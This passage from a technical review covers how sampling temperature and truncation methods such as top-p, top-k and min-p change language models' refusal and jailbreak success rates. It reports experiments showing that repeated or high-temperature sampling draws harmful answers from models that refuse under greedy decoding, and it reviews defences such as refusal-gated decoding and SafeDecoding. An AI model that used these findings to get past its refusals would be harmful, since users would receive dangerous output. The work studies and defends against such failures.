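where α is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has an FPR of 1 percent, the measured rate for one try is 1 percent. Over 49 tries with independent errors, 39 percent of requests would appear to have produced harm.

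Garbled text makes a judge more likely to flag harmless answers as harmful. Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that consisted only of special tokens because their judge had flagged them. Truncation removes much of the garbled text that appears at high temperatures, so part of its apparent safety benefit when a prompt is sampled many times could come from fewer false alarms. None of the numbers above measures how large that part is.

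### Changing top-k and top-p separately

Huang and colleagues reported the attacker's best result across all settings, which doesn't show how much each setting contributed. In *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed one setting at a time on models from the Llama 2 family and Alibaba's Qwen family, using harmful requests in English and a fixed random seed. They tested temperature and top-p at 0, 0.5 and 1, and top-k at 0, 50 and 100, each time leaving the other two settings at their defaults. They judged the answers with a Qwen model they had trained for the purpose, which had a balanced accuracy of 88 percent against human labels on English answers.

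Safety scores fell gradually as temperature or top-p rose. As top-k rose, the scores fell at first and then levelled off. Yuan and colleagues suggest that once k is large enough to include the tokens that separate a safe answer from an unsafe one, further tokens are too improbable to matter. The default top-p also removes many of the tokens that a larger k would admit. The lowest top-k value, 0, is hard to interpret because keeping zero tokens is impossible and some software turns top-k off when k is 0.

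These results support the idea that stricter top-p makes harmful answers less frequent, but the scoring method exaggerates the effect. Yuan and colleagues scored each model only on requests that it had answered safely under greedy decoding, so every model started with a perfect score and randomness could only lower it. They did not count cases where sampling turned a harmful greedy answer into a refusal.

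Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, got a different result for top-p. They varied the settings on two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the final answer. Both were small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of safe answers and the share of requests for which all answers, normally five, were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests with only safe answers dropped from 30 percent to less than 20 percent as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing p or k had no significant effect.

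One reason may be that these models often gave unsafe answers even under greedy decoding, the strictest possible truncation. On a standard set of 310 harmful requests, the smaller model answered 63.6 percent unsafely and the larger one 53.4 percent. Most of the harmful answers therefore did not depend on improbable tokens, and milder truncation could prevent few of them.

A low temperature can also make truncation redundant. The developer's default settings for these two models are a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 96 percent at temperature 1 and a compliant token has 4 percent. At temperature 0.6, the compliant token's probability falls to 0.5 percent. Top-p at 0.95 would then remove it, changing only one answer in 200. If Jiang and colleagues kept the default temperature while they varied p and k, one would expect small effects.

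### Harmful answers drawn under truncation

The main tests in *SAFECHAIN* bear on truncation more directly than the sweep does, because most of the models ran with top-p or top-k switched on. Jiang and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 60 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around safety training. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for four models, converted from the reported shares of safe answers.

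| Model | Decoding settings | Plain requests: unsafe answers | Plain requests: at least one unsafe in five | Jailbreak prompts: unsafe answers | Jailbreak prompts: at least one unsafe in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 3.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% | 54.0% |
| Sky-T1 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 47.0% | 66.7% | 47.6% | 64.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 28.4% | 48.0% |
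| DeepSeek-R1 | Temperature 1 | 6.3% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 44.0% |

QwQ and Sky-T1 still produced unsafe answers under strict truncation, with a top-p of 0.8 and at most 20 tokens available at each step. Even one such answer from a model shows that these settings did not make harmful output impossible for it. This conclusion depends on how accurately the answers were classified. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which agreed with human labels on 88.2 percent of a test set of 272 answers.

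QwQ and Sky-T1 also used the same decoding settings and started from the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but their developers trained them further in different ways. On plain requests, QwQ gave unsafe answers 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for Sky-T1, a gap that decoding settings cannot explain.

The wording of the request mattered too. With the same settings, QwQ's share of unsafe answers was 3.0 percent on plain requests and 33.6 percent on jailbreak prompts. Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model under its default decoding settings. It gave harmful answers to 14.9 percent of their plain English requests, but for 97.0 percent of the requests, at least one of ten disguised versions drew a harmful answer. Part of that increase comes from trying each request ten times.

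Long reasoning gives a model more chances to start producing harmful text. Jiang and colleagues found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. They also judged the reasoning and final answers of DeepSeek-R1 models separately, and on the plain requests, 22.4 percent of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. In such models, the first few tokens evidently do not determine whether the rest of the response is safe, so removing a compliant opening would not be enough to prevent harmful text.

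They got their largest improvement without retraining by forcing the model to begin with an empty chain of thought. This also happens during decoding, but it changes the text that every later distribution depends on, whereas truncation only shortens the list of tokens in each distribution.

### Temperature and inconsistent refusals

Several later experiments varied temperature and measured whether a model makes the same decision each time it gets the same request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He generated five answers per request at each of four temperatures, each with a different random seed, producing 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

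The share of requests whose label changed between seeds was higher at temperature 1.0 than at temperature 0 for all four models.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Labels changed even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to an inconsistent judge. For Qwen 2.5, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes.

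Full compliance did not rise with the number of changes, and its rate was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at temperature 1.0. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produced less coherent answers that failed to address the request, which would not be a sign of better safety training. Many of the changes may also have been between refusal and partial help, in which case the table overstates how often a model went from safe to fully harmful answers.

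The unstable decisions were concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3 percent of those about copyrighted material were unstable, with a compliance rate of 45.9 percent. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Truncation at the usual settings can do little about a request that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, because the opening words of both responses may be too probable for it to remove.

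Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found the same pattern in a larger experiment. They tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and three levels of precision. Quantization lowers precision by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A group of six models judged about 322,000 answers, roughly 2,000 for each of the 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature.

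Higher temperatures made the vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, with the instability measure reaching 53.0 percent at temperature 1.0, but average attack success in these models sometimes changed only modestly. Quantization to four bits left attack success the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. Prasad and Pal found little sign that quantization and temperature reinforce each other, since their combined effect was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

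The number of tries can reverse the apparent effect of temperature. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 16 percent under greedy decoding. At temperature 1.0, the rate was 12 percent with one try and 71 percent with 1,000 tries.

#### After further training

Many users of open models train them further on their own data, which can weaken refusals even if the data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether temperature matters more after such training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, repeating each run with five random seeds. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 and min-p 0.1 on 440 unsafe requests.

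Average harmfulness was always higher with sampling for the Llama models, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. The ranges for the Llama models overlapped considerably, and Fraser and colleagues warn that someone who trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. In the most extreme case, models trained on the same data had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed.

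Min-p at 0.1 is fairly strict. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 first, it keeps a token only if the token's original probability was at least about a fifth of the most probable token's. So unless the increase in the Llama models was noise, it came from fairly likely tokens. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of min-p because it did not include sampling at the same temperature without truncation.

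### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a model receives ten requests and, under greedy decoding, always answers two harmfully and eight safely. When it samples without truncation, the probability of a harmful answer is 0.84 for each of those two requests and 0.04 for each of the other eight. The table compares five ways of scoring this change, using expected values and assuming the answers are independent.

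| Measure | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Similar measure used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, one try per request | 20% | 20% | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Safe answers to requests that greedy decoding handled safely | 100% | 96% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Requests with five safe answers out of five | 80% | 65% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Requests with both safe and harmful answers in five tries | 0% | 26% | Larsen |
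| Requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries | 20% | 89% | Chouldechova and colleagues |

Two studies could use different measures and reach different conclusions about the same model behavior, with one reporting that the settings have no effect and the other that attack success more than quadrupled. The average for one try is the appropriate measure of what ordinary users will encounter. The chance of at least one harmful answer in many tries is a better measure of what a determined user can get, and it is more sensitive to truncation.

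The measure does not fully explain why top-p lowered safety scores in *S-EVAL* but had no significant effect in *SAFECHAIN*. The models also differed. The Llama 2 chat models refused most harmful requests. In such a model, many harmful answers begin with a token that is less probable than the first token of a refusal, and top-p can sometimes remove it. The small reasoning models complied with most requests under greedy decoding, so sampling could turn harmful answers into safe ones as well as safe answers into harmful ones.

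Models differ widely even under identical settings. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, gave 509 harmful programming requests to 70 models at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0, which removes nothing. They generated 10 samples for each model and used a trained classifier to sort the answers into refusals, harmless information, answers with a warning and direct answers. Among the models that rarely refused, some usually provided what was requested, while others gave harmless information instead. Larger models gave somewhat fewer direct answers (a correlation of −0.27).

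The subject of the request also had a strong effect. Models refused or gave warnings for most malware requests, but in three of the 26 subcategories nearly half of the responses were direct answers. A sweep over requests that every model refuses, or that every model answers, would find little effect from any decoding setting, because the setting can matter much only when the outcome is uncertain.

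#### Different judges on the same prompts

Two studies of reasoning models show how much results vary between laboratories. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models as Jiang and colleagues, on the same 250 jailbreak prompts. It used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and counted every failure to refuse as a successful attack.

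For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, they reported 64.4 percent, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found 50.4 percent of answers unsafe under greedy decoding. The figures were 59.2 and 51.2 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 54.0 and 45.2 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. Differences in decoding may have contributed to these gaps, but the judges and the definitions of success also differed. Gaps of 8 to 14 points are about as large as many of the effects that researchers attribute to temperature, so settings can be compared reliably only within a single study. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most papers on jailbreaks neither fix nor report the temperature, which makes their results impossible to compare.

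Chen and colleagues mainly tested PreSafe, a training method that teaches a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its chain of thought. On 313 plain harmful requests, the method cut the attack success rate of the 7-billion-parameter model from 66.0 to 5.4 percent. The temperature sweep in *SAFECHAIN* changed that paper's own measure for the same model by a little over 10 points. The two measures are not equivalent, but the comparison fits the theory, because training can change which answer is most probable, while truncation always keeps the most probable token, even a harmful one.

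### Zero harmful answers in a finite sample

A sweep can prove that a harmful answer is reachable, since one example is enough. It cannot prove the opposite by sampling. If n independent answers to a request are all harmless, the harm probability could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95 percent confidence level, even with a perfect judge. For five answers, the limit is 45 percent. For ten it is 26 percent, for 49 it is 5.9 percent, and for 392 it is 0.76 percent. Even with 10,000 answers per request, the number that Angell and colleagues drew, the limit is 0.03 percent.

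Experiments that sample 49 answers per request can detect changes in how often harmful answers appear, but they cannot show whether truncation has removed a harmful answer or the answer is only rare. If a request has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, 49 samples have a 95 percent chance of containing none, so the result will usually be the same if truncation lowers that chance to zero.

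Anyone with access to the full next-token distributions could check more directly whether a model can still produce a harmful answer under truncation, in the way that Chen and Wang checked when truncation leaves a single token. The tester samples harmful answers without truncation, then runs each one through the model again and checks whether every token would have been in the retained set. If any token would have been removed, the model can't produce that exact answer under truncation. Otherwise, the tester can calculate the answer's probability under truncation, however small, without sampling again. The check covers only the answers that the tester has already found, not other wordings of the same instructions.

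## Min-p and sampling at high temperature

At a high temperature, a model is less likely to give its usual refusal, but it is also more likely to write gibberish, which is useless to someone who wants dangerous instructions. Min-p and several newer samplers are meant to reduce the gibberish. If they succeed, more of the answers that aren't refusals will be readable.

### What min-p was designed to do

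Min-p began as a hobby project to find out whether small open models could write varied and interesting stories. Raising the temperature adds variety, but top-p then allows many poor word choices, which min-p was designed to prevent.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference between top-p and min-p with an unfinished sentence that attributes rainbows to the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent as the next word. At temperature 3, this drops to 34.4 percent. Top-p raises it only to 38.2 percent and still allows "water", "sunshine" and "a". Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9 percent, and "sunlight", at 19.1 percent.

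The main experiments used Mistral 7B, a small open model, with a min-p fraction of 0.05 or 0.1 and a top-p of 0.9. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two standard tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of school mathematics problems.

| Temperature | Science, top-p | Science, min-p | Mathematics, top-p | Mathematics, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
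| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The science questions have four options each, so guessing would score 25 percent. Min-p's scores at high temperatures are close to that, so they mainly show that the model still produced a recognisable answer. The mathematics problems test coherence better because they require the model to write out several steps. On these, accuracy still collapsed with min-p, but at a higher temperature. The collapse came at a still higher temperature in a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. At temperature 1.5 with min-p at 0.1, it solved 75.4 percent of the problems, almost as many as under greedy decoding (76.7 percent). With top-p at 0.9, it solved 28.8 percent.

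Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare each creative writing output with one sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. At temperature 1.5, min-p at 0.1 won 56.5 percent of the comparisons, but only 52.9 percent with a different random seed. They also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p scored higher than top-p, especially at high temperatures.

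### The dispute over min-p's benefits

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined this evidence and concluded that it does not show min-p to be better than older samplers. The original paper had left out a third of the human study's scores, those for sampling without truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures, and found it significantly better in five of the 12 comparisons. After a correction for testing so many differences at once, only its advantage in quality over untruncated sampling at temperature 3 remained significant.

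They also repeated the mathematics test on base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried six settings for each truncation method and compared the best score each sampler reached with the same number of tuning attempts. Min-p scored about the same as the others. When they reran the test with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher for two of 12 models.

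Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and defended comparisons at a fixed temperature, arguing that users often choose a temperature first. They also ran a second human study, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues instead concluded from its data that min-p did better than the alternatives only under conditions where all the samplers scored lower than they did elsewhere. A user who wanted the best stories would have no reason to choose those conditions.

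Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone benefits from a high temperature. A sampler can be no better than other samplers when each uses its best settings, yet still produce more readable text at temperature 2. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest min-p sometimes helps at high temperatures, but they stress that absolute performance is worse there. When a user or service has already chosen a high temperature, the relevant safety comparison is between samplers at that temperature.

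### How coherence can preserve a harmful answer

As the earlier refusal example showed, min-p can keep a compliant first token at temperature 2 that it would remove at temperature 1, if the software applies temperature before min-p. If the sampler then removes nonsense tokens at later steps, the model can continue in clear prose from an opening it would rarely have produced at a normal temperature. Otherwise, the answer soon becomes unusable. In their ethics statement, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that min-p could make misleading or harmful content more fluent, but they did not test this.

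In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with a different sampler. In a pilot run, Llama-3.1-8B with its default truncation (top-p at 0.9) gave garbled answers 70.5 percent of the time at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 percent of the time at temperature 2, so almost no answer at temperature 2 could have been a readable set of harmful instructions. For their main experiment, they switched this model to p-less sampling, a truncation method with no parameter for the user to set, which kept the text coherent. They then sampled ten answers per request at temperature 2. For 15.6 percent of the requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, at least one of the ten was coherent and not a refusal.

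### How often refusals survive a high temperature

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts from three public collections. A well-behaved model should refuse 1,300 of the prompts and answer the other 1,350. They first recorded each model's greedy response, then drew ten samples at each of three temperatures, with at most 128 tokens per response. They used a vote among three classifiers to identify refusals and a separate detector to flag garbled text. On 50 responses that three of the researchers labelled by hand, the classifiers' result matched the majority human label 45 times. The classifiers labelled the other five as refusals when most of the researchers did not, so the study may undercount non-refusals.

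The main measure is the share of refusals under greedy decoding that remain coherent refusals under sampling. At temperature 2, this share averaged 91.9 percent, ranging from 84.0 percent for Qwen3.8-27B on one collection to 97.9 percent for Gemma-4-12B on another.

All of these samples came from truncated distributions. Six models used the settings their developers ship or recommend, and none used min-p. The table shows how many of the prompts refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

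| Model | Truncation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
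| Gemma-4-12B | Top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | P-less | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The average non-refusal rate across the seven models rises from 11 percent at temperature 1 to 23 percent at temperature 2. Truncation therefore did not rule out non-refusals even at an ordinary temperature. Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens, so top-k at 20 limits the Qwen models to the 20 highest-ranked tokens at any temperature. Every token in their non-refusals was among those 20 at its step, though two of the models also used a repetition penalty, which can alter the ranking.

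Each model ran under only one truncation method, so the experiment cannot show which method is safest. The three Gemma models shared the same settings but had both the highest and the lowest figures at temperature 2, so differences between models evidently matter a great deal even when truncation is the same.

The lost refusals were also concentrated on certain prompts. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1 percent chance of losing its refusal on each try, 57 percent would lose it at least once in ten independent tries. The highest figure in the table is 38.2 percent, though the table excludes garbled responses, which the 8.1 percent includes.

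#### Refusals in different words

Most responses that departed from the stock refusal were still refusals. Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B's responses to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. The share that began with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5 percent at temperature 1 to 47.3 percent at temperature 2, while coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent. The model apologised less and more often warned that the request was illegal or redirected the user to something harmless. A calculation based only on the probability of the usual opening words would overestimate how often such a model complies.

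The main measure also counts only changes from refusal to answer, since it starts from prompts that the model refused. Sampling can also turn a greedy answer into a refusal. For Gemma-4-E2B, the overall refusal rate on the harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the three collections, was 96.0 percent under greedy decoding and 96.1 percent at temperature 2. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 92.0 to 86.3 percent. As in the earlier temperature experiments, the average can stay nearly constant even if a persistent user eventually gets a different answer to some prompts.

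#### Non-refusals and harmful answers

The figure of 38.2 percent is not an estimate of harm, because a coherent non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, including about 8 percent of those that Qwen2.5-7B refused, and an answer to a harmful prompt can be too vague to help anyone.

Howard and colleagues measured harm directly in two smaller groups. Among prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, 0.72 to 1.40 percent of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. They conclude that the risk for such prompts is low. However, this group excludes every prompt the model refused, and therefore most of the prompts that call for a refusal.

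The other group is closer to the question but contains only 31 greedy refusals, which began as if the model would comply and then declined. Ten samples for each at temperature 2 gave 310 responses, of which 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful, so at most 30 percent of the coherent non-refusals were harmful. The 31 prompts are unusual, and nearly all came from three of the models, so the ratio may not hold for refused prompts in general. Responses were also limited to 128 tokens, so any harmful text that would have appeared later was not counted.

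### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues propose a method that keeps a model's greedy refusals and samples everything else at the chosen temperature. It works as follows.

1. The model starts to answer with greedy decoding, and after each token the software checks whether the text could still be the beginning of a known refusal. "I" could be, because many refusals start with it.
2. If the text stops matching, the software throws it away and samples a new response from the original prompt at the high temperature.
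3. If the text keeps matching until the response ends, the user receives the greedy refusal.

The list of refusal openings combines an existing list, some handwritten phrases and 2 to 20 phrases learned for each model. The researchers kept a learned phrase only if at least 98 percent of the calibration responses containing it were refusals. Refusals are so uniform that a short check usually suffices. For example, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals to harmful JailbreakBench prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I".

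At temperature 2, this preserved 98.3 percent of greedy refusals on average, compared with 91.9 percent for ordinary sampling. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. For prompts the model doesn't refuse, the median response time rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percent, whereas generating a complete greedy answer first would nearly double it. A variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activations and often skips the greedy check added at most 0.5 percent.

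The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, where ordinary sampling would sometimes produce an answer. The share of harmless prompts that got an answer was 0.24 to 8.10 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling, depending on the model and the prompt collection.

#### A conditional rule compared with truncation

Truncation applies the same rule to every prompt, whereas refusal-gated decoding uses greedy decoding (top-k with k = 1) for prompts that the model refuses and the user's preferred settings for the rest. If the gate recognises a refusal and greedy decoding is repeatable, a user who resubmits the same prompt gets the same refusal every time. The probability of harmful text for that prompt is then zero, provided that the refusal itself is harmless. Ordinary truncation makes that probability zero only if it removes every possible harmful response.

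The gate missed 20.3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals and 2.5 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. Missed refusals went to ordinary sampling, where about a fifth of Qwen's were replaced by responses that weren't refusals. Most of the missed responses deflected the request, objected to it or refused in words that were not on the list. Greedy decoding also varied slightly between runs, and in 23 cases the check started from text that differed from the response the researchers had recorded earlier.

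Howard and colleagues describe the protection as empirical, with no formal guarantee. They add that the method does not help with harmful prompts that the model already answers under greedy decoding. Successful jailbreak prompts are usually of this kind, so the software would discard the greedy response that complied and sample another from the distribution the attacker has already shifted.

### SafeDecoding and successful attacks

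In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that when open models were under attack, "Sure" was often the most probable first token, but tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", still ranked near the top. Truncation favours the harmful answer in this situation, so their method raises the probability of the refusal instead.

They first make a more cautious copy of the model, called the expert, by training it on its own refusals to 36 harmful requests. For the first few tokens of each response, the software keeps only tokens that both models rank highly. It then gives each of them the score

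p + α(q − p),

where p is the original model's probability, q is the expert's and α sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.65 and 0.30. With α = 3, the score for "Sure" falls to 0.15 and the score for "Sorry" rises to 0.80. The refusal is now the most likely response, although both models preferred to comply. After the first few tokens, normal decoding resumes.

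Xu and colleagues tested the method on five open models against six kinds of attack. They report that it greatly reduced attack success without making the models less helpful. In Howard and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, which used plain requests at temperature 2, the method impaired responses to harmless requests much more.

| Prompts | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
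| Harmful, JailbreakBench: refused | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Harmless, JailbreakBench: answered | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Harmful, WildJailbreak: refused | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless, WildJailbreak: answered | 70.9% | 91.9% |

The expert in this comparison was a version of the older Llama 3, because Xu and colleagues had not released one for Llama 3.1. A better match might have refused fewer harmless requests. The harmless JailbreakBench prompts are also a hard test, because many of them resemble harmful ones. SafeDecoding did block harmful requests that the original model would have answered, which neither truncation nor the refusal gate is designed to do.

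## Estimates of rare harmful outputs by sampling and search

Some researchers have developed ways to estimate probabilities of harmful output that are too small for the experiments described so far to detect. Others search the tree of possible answers for a harmful one.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of their 313 plain harmful requests, using five open models with safety training. A small model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

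| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. With few tries, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 tries per request.

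With this many tries, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one false alarm, which is close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than that. Even if every flagged answer from that model was a false alarm, an error rate of one in 50,000, the same for all requests, would explain the figure. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18 points of the 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, though the judge may make more mistakes on that model's answers.

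#### Whether truncation was switched on

These figures have different implications for truncation depending on whether the models ran with it. The paper gives only the temperature for the five models. The example command in *LMTailRisk*, the code published with the paper, specifies the model, the number of answers and an output folder, but no temperature, top-p or top-k.

An option that a command leaves out may still be on by default. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* reports that the default settings of Llama-3.1-8B include a top-p of 0.9, so a script that loads those defaults would truncate unless it explicitly turned top-p off. Neither the paper nor the command shows whether truncation was on.

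If the answers were sampled from the full distributions, the figures measure the harmful answers that remain after safety training, and truncation might remove some or all of them. If the defaults applied, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 74.0 percent of the requests even with top-p at 0.9, which would be strong evidence that models can still produce harmful answers under truncation.

The greedy results do not have this ambiguity, because a model can still produce a harmful greedy answer under top-k, top-p or min-p at any setting. Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful greedy answers to 52 of the 313 requests, Llama-3.1-8B to five and Olmo-3-7B to one.

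### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and it still misses most harmful answers with a probability far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and they sample from this altered model, called the proposal. They then correct for the difference between the two models. The estimate of the harm probability is

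h ≈ (1/k) × Σ J(x) × P(x)/R(x),

where the sum runs over k answers drawn from the proposal. P(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model, R(x) is its probability under the proposal, and J(x) is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(x)/R(x) is the answer's weight. If the proposal produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original model, that answer counts for a thousandth.

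As a made-up example, suppose the original model can give only two harmful answers to a request, A and B, and the tester draws ten answers from the proposal.

| Answer | Original model, P | Proposal, R | Weight, P/R | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00033 | 3 |
| Any harmless answer | 0.9997 | 0.5 | not needed | 5 |

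The estimate is (2 × 0.001 + 3 × 0.00033)/10, or 0.0003, the true harm probability. The counts would vary in a real test, but the estimate is correct on average. Ten answers drawn directly from the original model would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including a harmful one. Direct sampling would need about 2,000 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy in this example. In the actual experiments the factor was 10 to 20, because a real proposal matches the original model's harmful answers less well.

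The method works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. Mixing some of the original model's distribution into the proposal at each step guarantees this. Altering the model more strongly produces more harmful answers, but they resemble the original model's less closely, so the weights vary more and the estimate becomes noisier. Angell and colleagues select the strength of the alteration automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

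#### How far the estimates can be trusted

Estimates from 1,000 answers drawn from the proposal generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 answers. It was also at least as accurate as direct sampling in estimating rates of excessive agreement with the user and of invented facts.

The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 direct samples was harmful, so it cannot validate the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. Importance sampling often underestimates the probability of harm when the proposal rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original model is most likely to give. Even an estimate of exactly zero, such as that for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request, does not prove that harm is impossible.

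The agreement between the two methods weakly suggests that both used the same distributions. If the weights used the full distributions while the direct samples came from truncated ones, the methods would have estimated different quantities. The evidence is weak because the comparison left out requests with no harmful direct samples, where truncation would have caused the largest disagreements.

Importance sampling of this kind needs the model's parameters, so an outside tester with only a restricted API cannot use it.

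Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, describe a newer method meant to reduce the number of samples further. They blend Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with a version of it that no longer refuses, and measure how often each blend complies with a request. The logarithm of this rate changed roughly linearly with the original model's share, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

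They tested the method on requests that the original model had never complied with in 100 tries, measuring how well it predicted which would succeed at least once in 100,000. It matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, their importance sampling used the non-refusing version without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found to reduce errors.

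### Estimating harm under truncation

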